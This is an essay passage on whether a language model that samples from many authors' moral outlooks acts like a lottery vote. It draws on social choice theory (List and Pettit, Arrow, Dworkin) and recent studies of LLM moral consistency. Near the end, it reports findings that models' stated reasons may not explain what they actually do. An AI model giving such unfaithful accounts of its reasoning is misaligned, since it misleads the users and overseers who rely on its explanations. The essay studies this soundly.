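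They think this exposes a flaw. Many donors who are unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more want to split their money. If each theory values spending on its cause in proportion to the amount, Nash's solution treats a 60–40 split and a 60–40 coin toss for the whole sum as equally good, but they doubt that such donors would be as happy with the coin toss. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like proportional splitting.

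In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. That version adjusts the moral theories' scales to match and takes a weighted sum of their values. The published version of the paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls the choice between the two an open question.

### Extreme outlooks over many draws

Suppose 1% of the weight belongs to an outlook on which a doctor should tell a sick woman that her illness is a punishment. Majority rule would never follow this outlook, but a lottery would follow it 1% of the time. The chance that the lottery follows it at least once in n draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

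| Number of draws | Chance that a 1% outlook comes up | Chance that a 0.1% outlook comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

If each of 1,000 patients got a separate draw, about ten would be told that they deserved to fall ill. A single draw for all 1,000 would instead give a 1% chance that all of them are told this.

Amar accepts lottery voting for legislatures but not for governors. If 2% of people vote for eccentrics, one eccentric among fifty assembly members can do little damage, because the members debate and then decide by majority. An eccentric governor could paralyse the state. He also rejects lottery voting for individual bills, because the losers could resubmit a bill the next day, much as a chatbot user can regenerate an answer. A model's answers aren't combined through debate and majority vote. Each of the ten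 patients gets an answer based on an eccentric outlook alone, so sampling from a model is closer to choosing a governor by lottery than an assembly.

Saunders hopes that people would vote more responsibly if any ballot might decide the outcome, since much support for extreme parties is protest voting. This hope doesn't carry over to a language model, because most of the people who wrote its training text didn't expect their words to be drawn in a lottery to decide anything.

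### Taking turns, and choices that nobody can undo

The lottery looks best over many small decisions. If a hospital settles twenty minor questions by lottery, such as visiting hours or the music in the waiting room, an outlook with a quarter of the weight would win five on average and have a 0.3% chance of winning none. Saunders prefers a lottery to a fixed rota because, under a rota, groups would try to get their turn on an important decision.

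Separate draws ignore how much each question matters under each outlook. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny divides her credence equally between two moral theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. The first theory mildly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction. The second mildly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. On a scale from −10 for the worst result to 10 for the best, letting the two die and funding extinction prevention scores 9 under each theory. Tossing a coin for each choice scores 0 on average under each, and a quarter of the time it leads Jenny to kill the one and help the homeless, which scores −9 under both.

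When a single choice is irreversible, an outlook that loses the draw gets no later turn to make up for the loss. The woman gets one prognosis, so an outlook with a quarter of the weight has a 75% chance of losing the only draw that matters to her care.

Repeated draws are no remedy, because they favour irreversible acts out of proportion to the weight of the outlooks that support them. A doctor who has withheld the prognosis this week can disclose it next week, as long as the woman is alive, but nobody can make her forget it. If the doctor draws a fresh ballot every week at the original odds, T comes up within four weeks with probability 87% (1 − 0.6⁴) and within eight weeks with probability 98%, although its weight is only 0.40. An irreversible act that only 1% favour becomes more likely than not after 69 draws.

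Amar points to juries, which handle such decisions differently. Courts choose jurors by lot, but the jurors then discuss the case and usually have to reach a unanimous verdict rather than leave it to chance.

### Who would exclude an outlook

Saunders would let courts strike down unjust results, as they already do under majority rule, so that every remaining option is tolerable. He also suggests that an option might need at least 10% of the votes to have any chance of being chosen. Amar would set the threshold at about 1% to stop people from voting for themselves in the hope of winning office, but he doesn't want it to silence eccentrics.

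Thresholds bring back problems that the ballot draw had solved. If an outlook with 12% of the weight splits into two versions with 6% each, a 10% threshold removes both. Followers of an outlook with 8% do better to misreport their view and vote for a larger outlook they can tolerate. Lowering the temperature when sampling from a model works like a soft threshold. At a temperature of 0.5, the 1% outlook's chance falls to about 0.03%, but the chance of family-first, which is not a fringe view, also falls.

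Excluding outlooks by content avoids these problems, but somebody has to judge which outlooks to exclude. Amar proposed lottery voting partly to reduce reliance on judges, who must make contested moral choices and may not resemble the people they protect. When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, 22 of the more than 500 active federal judges were black or Hispanic, and 6 were women. Amar also argues that lottery voting has the advantage that nobody has to define the pool, since it includes everyone who votes. In a language model, developers define the pool when they filter the training data, and the authors they leave out cannot appeal.

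Saunders concedes that these safeguards give up some democracy for better outcomes. The lottery itself can't settle which outlooks to exclude, because the 1% outlook would then have a 1% chance of excluding all the others.

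## What an aggregated ethic would need that the lottery lacks

Deciding which outlooks to exclude requires a moral view, which a random draw can't supply. An aggregated ethic could, because it is a single set of moral judgements formed from many outlooks and applied to every case. Doctors, patients and hospitals could reasonably expect it to give the same answer to the same question, answer related questions consistently, allow for compromise, consider how much is at stake for each outlook, and offer reasons that people can examine and revise.

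### How the lottery does on each requirement

On the prognosis question, two draws recommend the same thing only 34.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²), and five draws in a row agree less than 2% of the time. Drawing one author once for the whole model would make the answers stable, but they would then all come from one outlook. Answers should also stay the same under changes that make no moral difference. A son should get the same advice whichever option his question mentions first, telling his mother or keeping quiet, but any change in the prompt can shift the mixture's weights.

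The lottery does worst on compromise. It never recommends S (ask her how much she wants to know), although every outlook ranks S above the lottery, and both a weighted sum of values and logarithmic pooling favour S.

Suppose the question is whether the family may stay in the room while the doctor talks. Family-first people care about this a great deal, and everyone else slightly prefers privacy. The lottery keeps the family out 75% of the time, however large the difference in strength of feeling. A sum of values would let the family stay if family-first people cared more than three times as much as the others (0.75 / 0.25). Because the lottery doesn't account for stakes, its welfare loss can approach 100%, and an outlook that treats illness as a punishment gets its 1% of draws whatever harm it does.

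An essay by a truth-first author can contain good reasons for T (tell her everything), but nobody can give a reason why one doctor got that essay and another got a case for W (withhold it), since only the draw differed. The lottery is even harder to revise. Suppose a trial showed that bad news doesn't shorten patients' lives, contrary to what some comfort-first people fear. A user could describe the trial in a prompt and shift the lottery's weights for one conversation, but the next conversation would start from the old weights until developers trained the model on newer text.

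Whether the lottery's answers to linked questions are consistent depends on how many questions one draw covers. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows how such links build up over time. A political party votes in January to promise lower taxes and in June to promise more defence spending. When it votes in September on cutting other spending, it may have to either keep its answer consistent with the earlier promises or revise them.

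### A practice that the majority both condemns and allows

Take the general practice of keeping grim prognoses from patients. Suppose three equally weighted outlooks agree that it is wrong if and only if it causes serious suffering (P) and nothing outweighs that suffering (R). They disagree about P and R:

| Outlook | P: it causes serious suffering | R: nothing outweighs that suffering | The practice is wrong |
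|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns the practice | yes | yes | yes |
| Sees a greater good in it | yes | no | no |
| Sees little suffering in it | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each outlook is consistent, but a majority accepts P, a majority accepts R, and a majority denies what follows from them. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both, one finds only a valid contract, and one finds only a breach. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

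A single author who answers all three questions is always consistent, because each row is consistent. A conversation with a base model that matched its mixture would work the same way. If the first answer accepts P, only two outlooks remain possible. If the next accepts R, only the outlook that condemns the practice remains, and the model then calls the practice wrong. The model gives this sequence of answers with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is that outlook's weight.

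Suppose three members of a hospital committee each ask the model a different one of the questions in a separate conversation. Each conversation draws a new author, so the model accepts P with probability 2/3, accepts R with probability 2/3, and calls the practice wrong with probability 1/3. It accepts both P and R but denies that the practice is wrong with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27. It rejects at least one of P and R but calls the practice wrong with probability 5/9 × 1/3 = 5/27. The committee therefore gets inconsistent answers with probability 13/27.

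### Why no even-handed vote is always consistent

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends far beyond majority voting. They consider rules that turn any combination of individual judgements into one collective set. The collective set must be complete (for each statement, the group accepts either it or its denial), consistent (the group never accepts both) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts). They set three conditions for the rule:

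- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of individual judgements, as long as each person's own set is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: if people swap their sets of judgements, the result stays the same.
- Systematicity: if the same people accept two statements, the group treats those statements alike, and it follows the same pattern for every combination of judgements.

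They prove that no rule meets all of these demands if the group has at least two members and the questions include two independent statements, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction.

The table above is enough to prove the theorem for three people. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. P, R and "the practice is not wrong" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that the practice is wrong, which implies P, but it has rejected P. The argument works for any larger odd number of people if one accepts only P, one accepts only R, and among the rest, those who accept both outnumber those who accept neither by one. In an even-numbered group, an equal split on a single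 statement is enough, since the statement and its denial then have the same support.

### The ways out and what they cost

The best-known solution is to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. In the example, the group accepts P and R and concludes that the practice is wrong, although two of the three outlooks deny this. The result is always consistent when the premises are logically independent and determine the conclusion, but the procedure gives up systematicity because the group ignores its members' votes on the conclusion.

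Voting on premises can commit a group to a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the purchase. Yet every condition passes by two votes to one, which commits them to buying the device.

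Voting on premises also gives people a reason to lie. In the prognosis table, someone whose outlook sees a greater good in the practice could falsely deny P. P would then lose by two votes to one, and the group would conclude that the practice is not wrong, which is what that person believes. The group also has to agree on which statements are the premises, which is difficult because people often reason about ethics from conclusions to premises. A physician who is sure that the practice is acceptable may infer that something must outweigh the suffering.

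Groups can also avoid the problem if their members' views become more alike. List proved that majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of people if they can line up so that, on every statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The three outlooks above can't line up this way. The only outlook that calls the practice wrong would have to stand at one end, and the outlooks that share its view of P and its view of R would both have to stand next to it, but someone at the end of a line has only one neighbour. When people can line up, the majority's judgements are exactly those of the person in the middle, so the group again adopts one member's complete view.

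Another way out is to give up anonymity and let one person's judgements become the group's. A ballot draw picks that person at random. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, so the probability that the group accepts a statement equals the share of people who accept it, and anonymity and systematicity both hold for the probabilities. After the draw, the judgements are consistent because one person holds them all. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only rules that assign one fixed result to each combination of judgements. But a model that works this way calls the practice wrong in one conversation out of three.

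### Arrow's theorem

List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, compare their own result with Arrow's theorem, which came half a century earlier and concerns rankings. A ranking is also a set of linked judgements, since anyone who judges x better than y and y better than z must judge x better than z.

Arrow proved that no rule for turning people's rankings of three or more alternatives into a group ranking can satisfy all five of his conditions. The rule must work for every combination of individual rankings, and the group ranking must be complete and free of cycles. The group must rank x above y if everyone does, and its ranking of x against y must depend only on how people rank x against y. Nobody may be a dictator.

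In a standard proof, a set of people is "decisive" if the group ranks one alternative above another whenever everyone in the set does. The whole group is decisive because the group follows any unanimous ranking. The next step is to split any decisive set into two parts, G and H, and give people the rankings from Condorcet's cycle. Everyone in G ranks the alternatives x, y, z, everyone in H ranks them z, x, y, and everyone else ranks them y, z, x. Everyone in G and H ranks x above y, so the group does too. If the group also ranks x above z, it agrees with G against everyone else. Otherwise it ranks z at least level with x and therefore above y, which agrees with H against everyone else.

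Either way, one part has prevailed alone on one pair of alternatives. Since the group's ranking of a pair depends only on people's rankings of that pair, this part would prevail on it in every profile. A further step extends its power to all pairs, so the smaller set is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

A ballot draw escapes Arrow's theorem in the same way that it escapes List and Pettit's. If the group adopts the whole ranking on the drawn ballot, that ranking has no cycles, follows any unanimous preference and compares each pair without regard to other alternatives. The person drawn is a dictator for that decision, but nobody is the dictator in advance. A sum of values escapes the theorem by using the strength of preferences as well as their order, so it needs a common scale.

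### Dworkin's objection to checkerboard laws

If a model draws one outlook per conversation, its answers are consistent within each conversation but contradict one another across conversations. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to laws with this kind of inconsistency, which he called "checkerboard" laws. In one of his hypothetical examples, the people of Alabama disagree about racial discrimination, so the law forbids it on buses and permits it in restaurants. In another, the British disagree about abortion, so the law makes it a crime for women born in even years and leaves it legal for those born in odd years. Each side gets part of what it wants and would prefer the compromise to losing outright, but Dworkin expected most people to reject it.

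He argued that neither fairness nor justice explains this reaction. Fairness, in his sense, concerns how a society distributes political power, and a checkerboard can give each side its proportionate share. Justice concerns outcomes, and a checkerboard prevents some of the injustice that each side would see in its own total defeat. If we could rescue only some prisoners from torture, justice would hardly require us to leave them all there, even if luck determined which ones we saved. He concluded that people also value integrity, which requires a state to act on one coherent set of principles towards everyone, even when its citizens disagree about which principles are right.

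Drawing a separate ballot for each of 100 patients produces a checkerboard policy in which chance, rather than year of birth, decides how each patient is treated. A hospital that defended the results would have to appeal to a patient's right to know in some cases and deny that right in identical cases.

Westmoreland, writing in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*, rejects Dworkin's claim that only integrity condemns checkerboard laws. If he is right, and an ordinary principle of equal treatment is enough to condemn them, Dworkin's theory is weaker, but the objection to the lottery is stronger because it doesn't depend on accepting a new political value.

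Other replies favour the lottery. Someone who thinks withholding a prognosis is a grave wrong may care more that some patients hear the truth than that all patients are treated consistently, as with the prisoners. Dworkin applied his objection only to matters of principle and accepted arbitrary lines in matters such as zoning. Integrity is also a demand on a state, which acts in the name of all its citizens. Patients of two doctors already get different treatment, and few people would call that a checkerboard. The objection therefore seems strong against a model that sets one hospital's policy and weaker against a model that people consult as one opinion among several.

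### Why no rule meets every requirement

An ethic also needs a sixth property to count as even-handedly aggregated. The number of outlooks needed to settle a question should be the same for every question. This property combines anonymity and systematicity. The table compares six rules on all six properties.

| Rule | Same answer every time | Consistent on linked questions | Can choose S | Counts stakes | One set of reasons | Same count on every question |
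|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draw for every question | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, as probabilities |
| One draw per conversation | No | Within a conversation | No | No | Within a conversation | Yes, as probabilities |
| One draw for the whole model | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, one outlook's | Only before the draw |
| Majority vote on each question | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Majority vote on premises | Yes | Yes | Depends on the premises | No | Yes | No |
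| Weighted sum of values | Yes | For choices between actions | Yes | Yes, with a common scale | Only totals | No |

No aggregation rule can meet all the requirements. List and Pettit's theorem shows that a rule with one fixed set of answers can't both be consistent on linked questions and count outlooks the same way on every question. Counting stakes also conflicts with counting outlooks the same way, because it gives an outlook more influence on the questions where it has more at stake. The lottery can be consistent and treat every question alike because it doesn't have to give the same answer every time.

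A weighted sum comes closest to meeting the first four requirements, but it gives little information about P or R. It can assign S a score of 0.715 without settling whether patients have a right to know.

### The case for one coherent author per answer

Not everyone thinks that a widely used model should have one ethic. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, report an argument by Haas and colleagues that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments side by side. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, warn that treating a model's preferences as one ranking can average away coherent outlooks, each of which some users may endorse.

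The employees' pay vote supports this view. A synthesis can commit a group to something that every member rejects, and then nobody in the group could sincerely defend it. An answer from one author drawn at random at least expresses a view that somebody holds for reasons that fit together. A doctor who disagrees with it can say which step is wrong.

But a user receives only one draw, as Chawla and colleagues point out, and nothing in the answer shows that another draw might have recommended the opposite. A doctor who gets a well-argued case for W may take it for the model's settled judgement. Showing every reasonable answer together would solve this for someone who wants advice, and would let the woman's doctor see that S is everyone's second choice. It wouldn't help a model that has to act without asking anyone. Wasson and colleagues accept that applying a single ranking consistently may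 be the right aim in high-stakes settings with a fixed protocol. Drawing each answer from a single outlook therefore suits personal advice better than it suits a hospital that must treat similar patients alike.

### Whether assistant models have stable moral preferences

Assistants are now far from the lottery, but researchers disagree about whether they have reached one stable ethic. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have coherent values. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They sampled each choice repeatedly with the options in both orders, then fitted a numerical value to each outcome. These values predicted the choices better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a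 model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted value just over 60% of the time.

Some of these values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the question format had produced this result. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on two scales, only one of which had a neutral midpoint. The model favoured some countries over others when there was no midpoint, but chose "No preference" in every comparison when there was one. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they didn't test the ten-to-one figure itself, but the result suggests that forced choices can turn indifference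 into a ranking.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested stability on everyday disputes. They collected 2,939 posts from a web forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four assistants assign the blame. Three runs of the same post failed to agree fully in only 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Three draws from the prognosis mixture would fail to agree 88% of the time. The comparison flatters the assistants a little, because many of the posts were easier to judge and the researchers used a temperature of 0.4, which sharpens the probabilities.

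They then changed the posts without changing the conflict, and varied the instructions around them:

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt | 22.5% |

Small edits changed about as many verdicts as repeating the same question did, so the assistants were stable under small edits. But nearly a quarter of the verdicts depended on who told the story or where the instructions were placed. When the researchers gave no instructions and inferred verdicts from the advice, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Verdicts were least stable in hard cases. When the researchers altered the posts, verdicts that nobody was at fault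 changed 54% of the time, while verdicts against the other party changed only 8.9% of the time.

Models were more stable in other tests. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five newer models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded dilemmas, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), eight models gave the same answer to all five variants of a dilemma 57% to 69% of the time. That paper also cites the fact that at least three of the five answers always agreed as a sign of stability, but this must happen when there are only two options.

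Wasson and colleagues tested consistency across linked questions. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, with each wrong described in one sentence and violating one of seven moral principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 complete sets of choices across the five models. They read each model's probabilities for its first token instead of sampling answers.

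One of their tests was whether the choices could come from a lottery over rankings, with a new ranking drawn for each question. If so, any three principles x, y and z must satisfy

p(x over y) + p(y over z) − p(x over z) ≤ 1

because every ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. A model that always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, but judges x worse than z only half the time, scores 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. No lottery over consistent rankings could produce those choices. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed the full version of this test. A single ranking did better, since 36 sets followed one more often than not on every pair, but only 8 followed it with at least 90% probability throughout.

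Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistency, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, it moved physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad in Grok's ranking. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest and kept the same result in three of six comparisons. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all levels and both orders, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, and all ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the sets of choices that went into it. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so some of the coherence they found may come from the averaging.

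*ABHBench* (2026) reports that most models showed no significant effect of order and that all were more stable on moral choices than on others. This conflicts less with Wasson and colleagues' result than it seems to, because *ABHBench* counted only statistically significant effects, while Wasson and colleagues counted any change in the resulting ranking. They also turned off the models' reasoning, and leaving it on might have made the rankings more stable. But in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

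Chawla and colleagues found more support for the lottery. They asked seven open-weight models which of two characters a runaway car should hit, using every pair from 50 characters in the Moral Machine dilemmas, with four wordings and both orders. In nearly all the models and tasks they tested, no single ranking with random noise could explain the inconsistencies. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted held-out choices better than one ranking. On the scale where the prognosis mixture scores 2.9 positions, the models ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

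Human answers to the same dilemmas scored 2.57. The largest group, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and other law-abiding people of high status. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled the largest group's. It was stable and consistent, but it left out the minority's outlook, as plurality rule would.

Answers that fit a mixture of several rankings don't always reflect several outlooks. Explaining DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations also required a mixture, because the model sometimes placed Denver third among 50 American cities and sometimes 41st. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities, and some of the moral mixtures may have a similar cause.

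Newer and larger models seem more decisive. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), models such as GPT-5.1 put nearly all their probability on one action in each scenario, while a small Llama 2 model often split it between actions. But a decisive model can still judge badly. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral arguments that it had scored itself, which made it decisive but easily swayed. They treat keeping the same verdict when the options are swapped as a sign of consistency only, and test separately whether the verdict withstands the user's premises.

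Two papers also suggest that a model's stated values may not be the reasons for what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that seven models had measurable rankings of outcomes but did no better work on essays, translations and other tasks when the promised result was one they ranked highly. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices with uncertain outcomes described their later actions much better than the preferences the models had stated. A doctor who asks an assistant why it recommended W may therefore get a coherent principle that had little to do with the recommendation.
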